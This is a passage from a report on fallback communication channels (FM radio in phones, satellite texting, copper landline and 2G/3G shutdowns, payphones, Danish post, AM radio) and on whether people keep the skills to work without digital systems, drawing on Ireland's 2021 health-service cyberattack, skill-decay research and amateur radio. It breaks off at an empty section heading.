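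### Radios that owners cannot use

Some phones contain an FM radio receiver that their owners can't switch on. The chips that handle Wi-Fi and Bluetooth often include one, but the phone's maker has to connect it to an antenna and supply the software. An FM receiver can't send messages, but it can pick up news and evacuation orders when the mobile network is down. In 2017 Ajit Pai, then chairman of the US communications regulator, said that only about 44% of the top-selling smartphones in the United States had a working receiver, compared with about 80% in Mexico.

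After the hurricanes of that autumn, Pai urged Apple to switch on the FM receivers in its phones. Apple replied that the iPhone 7 and 8 had no FM chip and no suitable antenna. If so, no software change could let their owners listen to FM. Phones that can receive FM usually use a headphone cable as the antenna, and many newer phones have no headphone socket. In 2023 India's IT ministry asked makers not to disable FM receivers already in their phones. A cheap battery radio also receives FM, provided people buy one before the disaster.

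Phone makers have added satellite messaging as a fallback. Apple introduced emergency texts by satellite with the iPhone 14 in 2022, and in 2024 it let owners in North America send ordinary messages this way too. Google added a satellite emergency service to its Pixel 9 in 2024. Older models lack the hardware, and iPhones sold in mainland China came without the service. Apple has so far provided it free for an initial period, but Apple decides what to charge and which countries get it.

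Another kind of satellite service depends less on the phone's maker. In July 2025 the American operator T-Mobile launched one that uses Starlink satellites as mobile masts and works with many recent phones, but T-Mobile and SpaceX control who can use it. Both kinds are evidence that people are gaining channels as well as losing them, since very few people had a satellite phone before.

### How much safer is a closed phone?

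Closed phones seem to catch less malware. Nokia, which sells software that monitors network traffic for signs of infection, found that Android phones made up 26.6% of infected devices in 2020 and iPhones 1.7%, but there were also more Android phones to infect. If the networks in Nokia's data had the worldwide mix of nearly three Android phones to every iPhone, an Android phone was between five and six times as likely to be infected as an iPhone. The closed store doesn't account for all of the difference, because iPhones also tended to get security updates for longer.

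In 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of Android phones that used only its own store, and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. The rate was about eight times as high in the second group, but more than 99% of its phones had no such apps. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take other risks, so the source of the apps may not explain the whole difference.

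Google's more recent figure is that malware is 90 times more common from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification rolling out to all developers*. That figure compares app sources rather than phones, so it doesn't measure an owner's risk of infection. Forsythe also cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures cover all scams, many of which involve no app.

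A small risk can still justify some protection, since one fake banking app can empty an account. Checking developers' identities makes it more expensive for criminals to come back under a new name after Google removes an app. But it doesn't make the developers' code safe, and criminals can buy someone else's verified account.

### Would an owner's override be enough?

As an alternative to full lockdown, Zittrain proposed dividing a computer into two virtual machines, "Red" and "Green". The owner would keep important data and trusted programs in Green and experiment in Red, where a bad program could do less damage. Macs have a simpler arrangement, warning owners against software that Apple hasn't checked but letting them open it.

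In trials that began in Singapore in 2024, Google's scanner also stopped people from installing apps from browsers, messengers and file managers if the apps requested permissions that fraudsters often abuse, such as reading text messages. Google says the trials blocked 36 million risky installation attempts on 10 million devices that year, though nobody knows how many would have led to fraud. A Bluetooth messenger doesn't need to read text messages, so this kind of control could allow it.

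The advanced flow should keep much of the security benefit too, since most people will never turn it on and a caller demanding money within the hour can't wait a day. It will do less against investment and romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks gaining a victim's trust. Google has not published figures on how many people complete the flow or whether infections have fallen in the first four countries. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that 82% of respondents to an Android Authority poll called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, but the site's readers are mostly enthusiasts.

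An override is less useful for a messenger than for most other software because both people in a conversation have to turn it on. If one phone owner in 20 did so at random, only one pair in 400 could use the messenger. A group that includes iPhone owners can use the messenger only if Apple also allows the app, and Apple offers no comparable override outside the European Union and Japan.

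## Which older networks have been closed, and what has replaced them?

Someone whose phone can't run a new messenger may be able to use an older channel, if it still exists. Over the past 20 years, telephone companies, postal services and broadcasters have closed or shrunk many of the networks that people used before smartphones. The replacements usually do more on an ordinary day, but several lack a useful feature of the old network, most often the ability to work when the user's home has no electricity.

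### Copper telephone lines

A traditional telephone gets its power from the telephone exchange, which keeps a low voltage across a pair of copper wires running to the house. Lifting the handset completes the circuit, and the exchange responds with a dialling tone. The exchange has batteries and usually a generator, so a corded phone keeps working when the whole street loses power.

A digital landline sends speech as data over a broadband connection. Optical fibre carries no electrical power, so the customer's equipment has to plug into the wall. The router also needs mains electricity where the broadband still arrives over copper. The UK government's *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines* warns that these phones stop working in a power cut unless the customer has a battery or a generator.

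BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, will close its analogue network on 31 January 2027. The telecoms industry, not the government, made this decision in 2017 and originally set a deadline of 2025. Suppliers no longer make some of the parts needed for repairs. ISPreview's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026) adds that faults have become much more common and that running two networks side by side costs too much. Many of the copper wires will still carry broadband after the closure.

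The analogue network's share of British landlines fell from 41% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, according to ISPreview's *Gigabit broadband covers 87 percent of UK as 5G hits 97 percent* (2025). Openreach, the BT company that maintains most of the country's lines, had about 2.5 million analogue lines left to move in late April 2026. About one million remained six months later, including 300,000 business lines, according to Telecompaper's *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*. At that pace, roughly 200,000 will be left when the network closes.

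UK households that miss the January 2027 deadline for leaving the analogue phone network won't lose their phones at once. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, reported that they will get a temporary service called Emergency Voice Access, for which phone companies pay Openreach at least £35 a month before tax. Businesses don't get the same protection, and some of their lines serve forgotten alarms or lift phones.

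Many homes had lost the benefit of exchange power long before the switch-off. Ofcom's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018) cites a survey in which 68% of landline customers had only cordless phones, which rarely work in a power cut because the base unit needs mains electricity. About two million adults lived in homes with a landline and no mobile, and about half of the people in such homes used a cordless phone. These figures suggest that around one million adults, who have the most to lose from the switch-off, had no mobile but did have a phone that would work in a power cut.

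Some institutions also relied on the power supplied through the phone line from the telephone exchange. In a comment under ISPreview's article about the emergency lines, a hospital worker described a phone line in the emergency department that would work even if the hospital lost both electricity and internet. Every replacement the supplier had offered needed one or the other.

### An hour of battery

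In 2011 Ofcom told companies that a phone service over fibre should always come with a battery lasting at least an hour. Its 2018 guidance kept the one-hour minimum but limited free batteries to people who depend on their landline, for example because they have no mobile signal at home. Ofcom reasoned that most people by then had mobiles, and that most landline customers' phones would fail in a power cut anyway.

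The Communications Consumer Panel wanted at least two hours of backup power for everyone covered and eight for those most at risk. Verizon, an American telecoms company, objected that a battery in the home is unreliable protection because the same power cut may stop equipment in the street cabinet or the exchange. In a letter in January 2025, Ofcom said that the major phone companies had agreed to go beyond the one-hour minimum. A US federal rule made American companies offer customers a battery or similar solution lasting up to 24 hours, which they could charge for, but the rule was written to expire in September 2025.

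For most British customers, the recommended backup is a mobile phone. This is sensible if the power fails in one house or street, since the nearest mast probably still has electricity. If a whole region loses power, the mast may stop as well as the router, since most British masts have less than an hour of backup power. ISPreview reported an Ofcom estimate that installing an hour's backup wherever feasible would have cost £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion, or about £13 to £26 per person in the country. Ofcom did not think it proportionate to require this. ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ofcom told operators to take "robust measures" against power cuts and suggested that they consider places where a failure would do most harm.

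### Personal alarms

The switch-off has been most dangerous for people with personal alarms. The wearer presses a button on a pendant or wristband, and a base unit plugged into the phone line calls a monitoring centre. About 1.8 million people in Britain use these systems, and concern for them was the main reason for moving the deadline to 2027. Digital services can distort the tones that older alarms send down the line, and the alarms now also depend on a router, which needs power.

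Virgin Media disconnected some alarm users who had not responded to its messages about the change, even though it knew the risks. Ofcom (2025) found that the disconnections put thousands of vulnerable customers at direct risk of harm, because their alarms could not reach the monitoring centre while their lines were off. It fined the company £23.8 million for failures between August 2022 and December 2023. Ofcom also found weaknesses at BT and closed the case after BT agreed to changes, as Jackson reported in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users* (2026).

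A careful company could have avoided these failures in managing the change. Phone companies now promise to send an engineer to test the alarm after the switch and to give vulnerable customers a free battery, according to the UK government's *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak*. But the consumer group Which? found in *Closing the Gaps* that some firms have kept selling analogue alarms that won't work on the new lines. The battery guidance also protects only calls to the police, fire, ambulance and coastguard services, while a personal alarm normally calls a private monitoring centre.

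### Copper in the United States

Only 5% of American households still have copper phone service, according to *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Modern Networks* (2026), a fact sheet from the US communications regulator, the FCC. In March 2026 the FCC voted to make it easier for companies to close these lines. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) argued that old rules had forced companies to keep customers on broken networks at great expense. The telephone company AT&T says it spends $6 billion a year on about 4,600 copper exchanges, or roughly $1.3 million each.

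AT&T plans to retire most of its copper network outside California by the end of 2029. It has permission to end service across more than 30% of the area its copper network covers, and the first closures under its latest approval could begin as early as 15 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint*. Customers can move to a mobile line or to a landline replacement that runs over AT&T's broadband networks.

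California has been harder for AT&T because the state has its own rules on copper retirement. In June 2026 the FCC approved ending copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations there. In early July the FCC was still considering whether to override the state's rules, Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Gets FCC Approval for Calif. Copper Retirement* (2026) reported.

In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), the FCC commissioner supported the March order but warned that the change falls hardest on rural, remote, tribal and low-income communities, where the alternatives are least developed. A national figure like 5% can hide this, because people with poor mobile coverage may be overrepresented among the remaining copper customers.

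### 2G and 3G mobile networks

Mobile operators close their older networks to reuse the radio frequencies for 4G and 5G, which can carry far more data. The big American operators closed 3G in 2022. British operators began closing theirs in 2023 but have kept 2G for basic phones, smart meters and other devices. They have promised to close 2G by 2033, and O2 will start in summer 2029, according to Jackson (2026), *O2 UK Set to Start 2G Mobile Network Switch Off*.

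Closing these networks can disable a phone that seems modern. The first 4G networks carried only data, so phones dropped back to 3G or 2G for calls. Later models could make calls over 4G, but only with the right software and settings for each operator. Some used 4G for ordinary calls but still went back to 3G for emergency calls, so their owners had no warning that anything was wrong.

Australia's last two 3G networks, Telstra's and Optus's, began shutting down on 28 October 2024, after the country had already closed 2G. Earlier that year, the government estimated that about 740,000 people had 4G phones that could not call the emergency number, 000, without 3G. The companies delayed the closure, contacted customers, and set up a number that people could text to check their phones. The government also ordered operators to refuse service to any phone that could not call 000, so that people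 would discover the problem before an emergency.

Those precautions missed some phones. In October 2025, soon after the Optus outage, Telstra disclosed that about 70 older Samsung models could fail to reach 000 when Vodafone's was the only network available, because they tried to use Vodafone's 3G network, which had been shut down. Most needed a software update, and 11 models needed replacing. The following month, a person in Sydney died after an older Samsung phone with outdated software failed to connect to 000.

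A 2G phone of any brand could generally make calls on any compatible 2G network. Today a phone may have the right radio and still be unable to make calls because its maker and the network operator have not set it up to work on that network. The published standards are as open as before, but phone owners depend more on cooperation between the two companies.

### Payphones

A payphone lets someone make a call without owning a phone or having an account, which is useful after a theft or when a battery runs out. It also lets them call without revealing who they are.

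Britain had about 92,000 phone boxes in 2002 and about 21,000 by 2021. Over roughly the same period, call time fell from about 800 million minutes a year to 7 million, mainly because people had bought mobiles. But the remaining calls included almost 150,000 to the emergency services in the year to May 2020. In 2022 Ofcom made rules to protect about 5,000 boxes, including those in places with poor mobile coverage or many accidents, and required some to have batteries for power cuts.

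New York removed its last city-owned payphone in 2022, after replacing thousands of them with kiosks that offer free calls and Wi-Fi. In Australia, Telstra instead made national calls from its roughly 15,000 payphones free in 2021, and use rose sharply. Price was therefore part of the reason demand had fallen, and people without a working mobile still found payphones useful.

### Letters in Denmark

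PostNord, owned by the Danish and Swedish states, delivered its last letter in Denmark on 30 December 2025. Danes sent about 1.4 billion letters in 2000 and 110 million in 2024. PostNord removed its 1,500 red letterboxes and now delivers only parcels there.

Danes can still send letters through DAO, a private company that delivers across the country. Senders hand their letters in at a shop or pay extra for collection from home. The law still requires the government to ensure that someone provides a letter service. But Danes no longer have a publicly owned letter service with its own letterboxes, and the change has been hardest for people who can't easily reach a shop.

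The state did more than the technology companies to reduce demand for letters. Since 2014 it has sent its own mail to citizens through a system called Digital Post, unless they obtain an exemption. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them old, still receive official letters on paper. Everyone else needs a digital identity to read messages about taxes or hospital appointments. If Digital Post fails, letters can't quickly replace it, even with a working postal company, because the authorities would first have to print and send them.

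### AM, long-wave and short-wave radio

Radio signals at low frequencies travel a long way. A long-wave transmitter can cover most of a country because its signal follows the curve of the earth, and a short-wave signal can reach another continent by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. AM stations, which mostly use medium wave, can cover several hundred kilometres, especially at night. A cheap battery radio can receive them all, and any number of people can listen at once. Nobody can see who is listening, which matters where governments punish people for following foreign news.

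Long-wave radio uses a lot of electricity, sounds worse than FM or digital radio, and has lost much of its audience. Germany's national broadcaster ended its long-wave service in 2014, France Inter at the end of 2016, and Ireland's RTÉ in 2023. Listeners moved to FM, digital radio and the internet. FM and digital signals have shorter ranges, so they need many more transmitters, but a fault at one affects fewer people.

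Australia's public broadcaster ended its short-wave service to the Pacific in January 2017 to save about A$1.9 million a year. It said that FM and the internet now served listeners better, but people on remote islands had used short wave for cyclone warnings. Chinese state radio later took over some of the frequencies. The BBC had also cut back on short wave, but it added four hours a day of English news for Ukraine and parts of Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It could do this within days because it still had access to working transmitters.

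AM receivers are also disappearing from cars. Electric motors interfere with AM reception, and several carmakers, including Tesla, BMW and Volvo, left AM out of some or all of their electric models. A US bill, the AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act, would require AM radio in all new cars at no extra charge. Its supporters point to the 77 stations with backup power and protected equipment that the federal government uses for emergency broadcasts. Together, these stations can reach more than 90% of Americans. Carmakers reply that the rule would add cost and that drivers can get warnings on their phones. Committees in both houses of Congress approved the bill in 2025, the House committee by 50 votes to 1 in September, but neither full house has voted on it yet.

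A carmaker that leaves out AM makes the choice for every driver who buys that model, much as phone makers do with FM receivers.

### What people have gained

Governments can now send a warning to every compatible phone in an area using cell broadcast, in which a mast transmits one message to all phones in range at once. The sender doesn't need anyone's number, and adding recipients doesn't increase congestion. Britain dismantled most of its Cold War sirens in the early 1990s and had no national replacement until it launched phone alerts in 2023. In December 2024 it used them to warn about three million people in Wales and south-west England of dangerous winds from Storm Darragh.

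Phone alerts can include instructions on what to do, whereas a siren only signalled that something was wrong. The alerts use an open standard and work across phone brands and operators, so recipients don't need to use the same app. They do require a working mast nearby and a charged phone.

Mobile coverage is also far wider than it was when people relied on phone boxes. At least one operator provides 4G across 95% of Britain's land area, according to thinkbroadband, so a walker who breaks an ankle on a hillside can usually call for help. Indoors, individual networks reach only 78–84% of rural homes and businesses. Some people in the remaining buildings are losing a copper line that worked in a power cut and have no mobile signal to replace it, though many can call over Wi-Fi while the power is on.

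Satellite links to phones can fill some of the gaps in mobile coverage outdoors. In December 2024 the operator One NZ launched a text service across New Zealand using Starlink satellites, at first on only a few phone models. It works where there are no masts, but the user needs a clear view of the sky.

The networks compare as follows:

| Network | Without mains power at home | Reach | Capacity | Owners |
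|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper landline | Works with a corded phone | Almost every home, but only at the socket | One call at a time on an ordinary line | Usually one company in each area |
| Digital landline | Needs a battery | Homes with a suitable broadband connection | Calls and large amounts of data | Many sellers, but often only one or two physical networks in each area |
| 4G and 5G mobile | Works while the phone and mast have power | 95% of British land from at least one operator | High, but shared by everyone near the mast | Three network operators in Britain |
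| Letters | Works | Every address | Large documents, but takes days | Usually one main company in each country |
| AM and long-wave radio | Works with a battery radio | Hundreds of kilometres from one transmitter | One-way, to any number of listeners | Several broadcasters |
| Satellite link to a phone | Works while the phone has charge | Outdoors, in countries with the service | Mostly texts and small amounts of data | Very few satellite companies |

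In a long regional power cut, a household's digital landline and mobile phones may fail within hours of each other. A copper phone would have kept working as long as the exchange had power.

### Are platforms to blame?

Proprietary platforms played a fairly small part in most of these closures. The copper network's main problems were its age, which made it hard for BT to find spare parts, its running costs, and competition from mobile phones and fibre. Operators closed 3G to make room for 4G, payphone users switched to mobiles, and Denmark moved its official mail to a government system.

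The old equipment was also becoming less reliable. The number of serious resilience incidents British companies reported fell from 1,518 to 616 in a year, and an independent report published by the UK government attributes much of the fall to the move away from copper. People who keep a copper line may therefore have more faults in an ordinary year but better protection in a power cut.

Platforms had some indirect influence on these closures. Free messages and calls took revenue from telephone companies, which made old networks harder to justify maintaining, and smartphones made faster data more valuable than basic voice coverage. But SMS, the service that messaging apps replaced most directly, is still available on nearly every mobile phone. It lost most of its traffic in countries such as Argentina without closing, partly because it costs operators little to run on newer networks.

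Many of the old networks were also monopolies, and some were as closed as any modern platform. Until 1968, AT&T largely barred American customers from connecting equipment made by anyone else. The British Post Office ran nearly all of the country's telephones until 1981, and most households had to rent their phones from it. People with a bad telephone company in 1970 usually couldn't switch to a better one.

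The old monopolies had duties that messaging companies generally lack. AT&T must notify its customers, make sure adequate replacements are available and get the FCC's permission before it ends a landline service. These rules don't apply to Meta, so it could close WhatsApp in the United States without first making sure its users had another way to reach each other.

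## Have people and organisations lost the skills to manage without platforms?

A fallback needs working equipment and people who can use it. The ITU report claims that the ability to cope without digital systems has eroded, but it treats three problems with different remedies as one. A nurse who kept paper charts in 1995 may have become slow at it and need a refresher, while one who qualified in 2015 may never have kept one and need to learn how. A hospital may also have a plan for working on paper that nobody has ever tried, and need to run a drill.

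### What the ITU report offers as evidence

The claim about lost skills has no footnote, and most of its support comes from scenarios the panel invented. In the solar storm scenario, hospital staff who trained only on electronic records cannot find patient information, and bank branches without cash cannot serve customers. Neither problem is mainly due to a lack of skill, since a nurse skilled with paper charts still can't read a record that exists only on a server, and a bank clerk can't hand out cash the branch doesn't have.

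The only real-world example is aviation. According to the ITU report, satellite navigation has replaced traditional piloting skills so thoroughly that the industry recognised the problem and introduced special training to keep pilots able to fly without it. The report says the same principle applies in every sector, but gives no evidence from the others.

Tests of pilots give a more mixed picture. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers usually handled, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may keep some parts of an old skill and lose others.

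### How fast do skills fade?

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, which combined the results of many earlier studies. They compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the trainees differed from one another. A result of −1 means that, after the period without practice, the average trainee performed worse than about 84% of trainees had at the end of training.

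Tatel (2023) reports the 1998 figures in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, including only skills that involve physical movement. The table shows the average change in performance, with the number of results averaged in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel's repeat, accuracy at physical skills |
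|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 figures, trainees seem to have lost more skill after one to two weeks than after one to three months, which is unlikely to be true of any one person. Each row combines different studies of different tasks, and some rows have very few results. Both columns show large losses after six months or more. The repeat analysis shows an even larger loss after a year, but that figure comes from only 219 people.

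Tatel then assembled a much larger set of 1,352 results from 457 sources. For each month without regular use of a skill, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations and speed by about 0.06. The published version of this research, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

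These averages cover a wide range of results. Accuracy declined more slowly at real-world tasks, such as medical procedures, than at tasks invented for the laboratory. It also declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task, which is a good reason to hold short, regular drills. A separate meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller overall loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse.

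The figures apply better to someone who took a weekend radio course than to someone who worked a telephone switchboard for 20 years, because most of the people in these studies had only recently learned the skill. People generally keep a skill for longer the more they have practised it, and they tend to relearn it faster than they first learned it. Tatel cites an extreme case of skill loss, a 2014 study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

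### Phone numbers and other things people leave to their phones

People may also stop remembering information because a device stores it for them. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on this in 2011. In one, people typed trivia into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more. In another, people were better at remembering which folder a fact was in than the fact itself.

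Another of the four experiments has not been replicated. In it, people took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google" after difficult questions, which suggested that the questions had made them think of computers. In 2018 a large project repeated 21 social-science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, including this one, and did not find the effect. A further attempt in 2020 found no conclusive evidence for it either. The result about saving has more support. In 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only when they had reason to trust the computer to save it.

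In 2015 Kaspersky, which sells security software, surveyed 6,000 adults in eight European countries about the phone numbers they remembered. In Britain, 45% said they could recall their home number from when they were ten, but only 29% of parents knew their children's numbers and 51% of people knew their partner's. People had probably dialled their childhood numbers by hand hundreds of times. The answers are self-reported, and the survey has no figures from before mobile phones for comparison.

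Not knowing phone numbers matters mainly when a phone is lost, stolen or out of power, because the owner may have to borrow a stranger's phone and will need a number from memory or paper. If only WhatsApp fails, the owner can still ring people from the phone's contact list. People before mobile phones didn't remember every number either, but they had address books and printed directories. Those directories usually leave out mobile numbers. Carrying a card with five numbers in a wallet would solve most of this problem.

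### Ireland's health service goes back to paper

Cyberattacks on hospitals come closest to a natural experiment on whether people can still manage without platforms, because thousands of people suddenly have to work without systems they use every day. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service. The HSE switched off all its systems to contain the attack, and staff at about 4,000 sites lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phone lines.

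PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that staff switched to mobile phones, analogue phones, fax machines and meetings in person. For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups with 36 of the staff four to five months after the attack. Those staff had also set up Gmail accounts, used WhatsApp on their own phones and sent things by post. They managed without the health service's computers, but partly by using services from Google and Meta. They would have found it much harder if the mobile networks had failed too.

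Many of the staff had never kept records on paper, because they had always worked with computers. Colleagues who remembered the old methods trained them, and together they designed new forms. Radiologists went back to printing film. This is good evidence for part of the ITU's claim, since much of the workforce did lack the skill. But they learned it during the crisis, because enough experienced colleagues were still there to teach them. In 20 years most of those colleagues will have retired, and staff may have to learn from a manual.

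Neither source records when the paper methods were working properly. Staff kept services going at a basic level from early on, but under great strain. One clinician described working days of more than 16 hours and still waking at four in the morning in a cold sweat over decisions they had made. Staff in the focus groups found the attack more stressful than the whole COVID-19 pandemic up to then.

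Missing information seems to have caused more trouble than missing skills. Radiotherapy staff had to stop treatment and couldn't identify their patients to tell them not to come in. Clinicians rebuilt some very high-dose treatments from memory. Some services had backups of basic patient data, but these covered only the last 7 to 15 days and soon became useless. A printed list of the coming week's patients and their phone numbers would have helped the radiotherapy department more than practice with paper forms.

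The attack barely disrupted services that had never moved off paper. One member of staff in community care called its effect "negligible", and another said that people had more time to sit and talk to residents. PwC judged that the parts of the health service still using paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients, but also took this as a sign of how much modernisation Ireland needed. Both judgements can be true, because electronic records help patients whenever they are working.

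The HSE had not rehearsed for a failure on this scale. According to BLG (2022), a law firm that summarised the review, the HSE had no tested way of communicating outside its normal systems and no list of which systems to restore first. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers published the key to unlock the HSE's data after six days.

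### What happened to patients

Moore and colleagues reported no evidence that care immediately after the Irish attack had harmed patients, but staff worried that they had missed people who needed to be seen and that the consequences would take years to appear. The health service commissioned the research and the participants volunteered, so the most critical and the most exhausted staff may not have taken part.

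Evidence from other countries is more worrying. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. In one of them, Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that deaths in American hospitals rose by 34–38% while an attack kept systems down. If 3 in 100 patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 would die during an attack. They estimated 69 to 76 extra deaths between 2016 and 2021 among patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, or about one a month.

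Not all of these deaths can be blamed on forgotten skills. Attacks also disable scanners, laboratory equipment and radiotherapy machines, for which no manual method exists. Some of the worst results come from hospitals whose own computers were working. During one attack, survival without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5% among people brought to neighbouring hospitals after a cardiac arrest. The number of patients was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The likely cause is overcrowding, since these hospitals took in the patients and ambulances that the attacked hospital turned away.

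Communication failures come up repeatedly in the review. Hospitals lost email, landlines, pagers and fax, and some lost the intranet pages with their instructions for urgent conditions. When call alarms failed, nurses gave patients bells and whistles instead. Staff on Reddit described patients dying while nobody could reach the right doctor. Straw and colleagues counted 184 posts that described harm to patients, but could not check what had happened in each case.

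Working on paper can keep a clinic open at reduced capacity. At one American cancer service, outpatient visits initially fell by 41% after a cyberattack, and visits for chemotherapy and other infusions by 63%. Doctors drew up rules for who should get chemotherapy first, based on how badly patients' organs were threatened and how much pain they were in.

Two cyberattacks on American hospitals in October 2026 followed much the same pattern. Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reported that the hospital kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere. The University of New Mexico's health system told people not to come to its main hospital and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according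 to the Associated Press's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

In both cases, the fallback for the sickest patients was another hospital, which works only if one is close enough and can provide the same care. The hospital in New Mexico is the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the category for the most serious injuries (Associated Press, *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances*, 2026). Research reviewed by Straw and colleagues found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further from a rural hospital under attack than from an urban one.

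### Are radio skills dying out?

Amateur radio operators can talk across a city or a continent without a phone company or the internet, and interest in such skills does not appear to have declined in the United States. The number of licences there rose 15%, from about 656,000 in 2007 to about 755,000 at the end of 2018, while the population grew by about 9%. The total peaked a few years later and has since slipped, but it remains well above the 2007 level.

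In Japan, by contrast, the number of licensed amateur radio stations fell from about 1.36 million in 1995, then the most of any country, to fewer than 400,000 by the early 2020s. Many Japanese had used amateur radio to keep in touch with friends on the road or on ski trips, and they gave up the skill because mobile phones were more convenient.

Licence counts are an imperfect measure of skill in either country. An American licence lasts ten years, so the total includes people who have lost interest or died. About half the holders have only the entry-level licence, which gives limited access to the short-wave bands that reach other continents. They earned it by passing a 35-question multiple-choice test, without having to show that they could set up an aerial or pass on a message accurately.

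The operators are also fairly old. The American regulator's totals do not include ages, but surveys by radio clubs have generally found that a typical member is near retirement or past it. Club members are probably older than licence holders as a whole. As operators age, their numbers could fall sharply in the next 20 years, though people who take up the hobby in retirement, when they have more time, will replace some of those who die.

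Morse code has declined much more clearly as a working skill. Ships stopped relying on it for distress calls in 1999, when a satellite and digital radio system replaced it. In 2003 an international conference let countries drop it from their amateur radio tests, and the United States did so in 2007. The number of American licences then grew, although new applicants no longer had to know Morse. Some people learn it anyway, and a club that began teaching it online from Long Island in 2018 has attracted thousands of members. The decline matters little in an emergency, because most messages can go by voice and computers can send text over radio links too weak for speech.

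Only a small share of amateur radio operators train for emergencies. The main American volunteer group, the Amateur Radio Emergency Service, had roughly 30,000 members in the late 2010s, or about 4% of licence holders. Britain's equivalent, RAYNET, dates from the North Sea flood of 1953. In a blackout, a few volunteers who practise every month are more useful to a town than a much larger number of licence holders who never use their radios.

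### Writing without an AI tool

AI writing tools raise a similar worry about a more basic skill, because people who let a chatbot write their emails and letters may get worse at writing them on their own. Most studies of these tools measure how people write while using them, which doesn't show whether this happens. Two studies from 2025 took the tool away and came to different conclusions.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the former ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connections between regions than in people who had written unaided from the start. Critics objected to the small sample and to the analysis of the recordings. The comparison was also uneven,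 because the unaided writers had already practised three times, and weaker connections in the brain do not necessarily mean worse writing.

Benjamin Lira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which more than 2,000 people practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. A day later, everyone took a writing test without it. Those who had practised with the tool improved more, despite putting in less effort. In a follow-up experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example did just as well, so the benefit probably came from having a good example to copy. Cover letters are short and formulaic, and one practice session can't show the effects of letting a tool write everything for years. The experiment is still better evidence than the brain recordings, because it measured the writing itself.

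### What researchers have yet to measure

The ITU's claim is about change over time in every sector. Testing it would require repeating the same exercise every few years with comparable people. Most of the evidence described here comes from a single point in time. The Irish focus groups found that many staff had never used paper records, but did not show whether a similar group would have coped better in 2005.

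The hospital studies also don't separate the harm caused by missing skills from the harm caused by missing records, broken machines and crowding at neighbouring hospitals. Each has a different remedy. If missing records cause most of the harm, hospitals should print more lists and keep better offline copies. If staff are slow and make mistakes on paper, they need practice.

Research on skill decay mostly covers individuals and short periods of disuse. Of the 493 periods in Tatel's main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. An organisation, by contrast, may go a decade without a serious outage. Switching a hospital to telephones is also a group effort, in which people have to know whom to ring and who will write down the answer.

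Hospitals could fill some of these gaps cheaply during planned maintenance, when their systems are already down. They could time how long a ward takes to get a blood result by phone and count the errors. Comparing wards that had held a drill in the past six months with wards that had not would give a first estimate of how much drills help.

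## Do fallback channels work in real emergencies?

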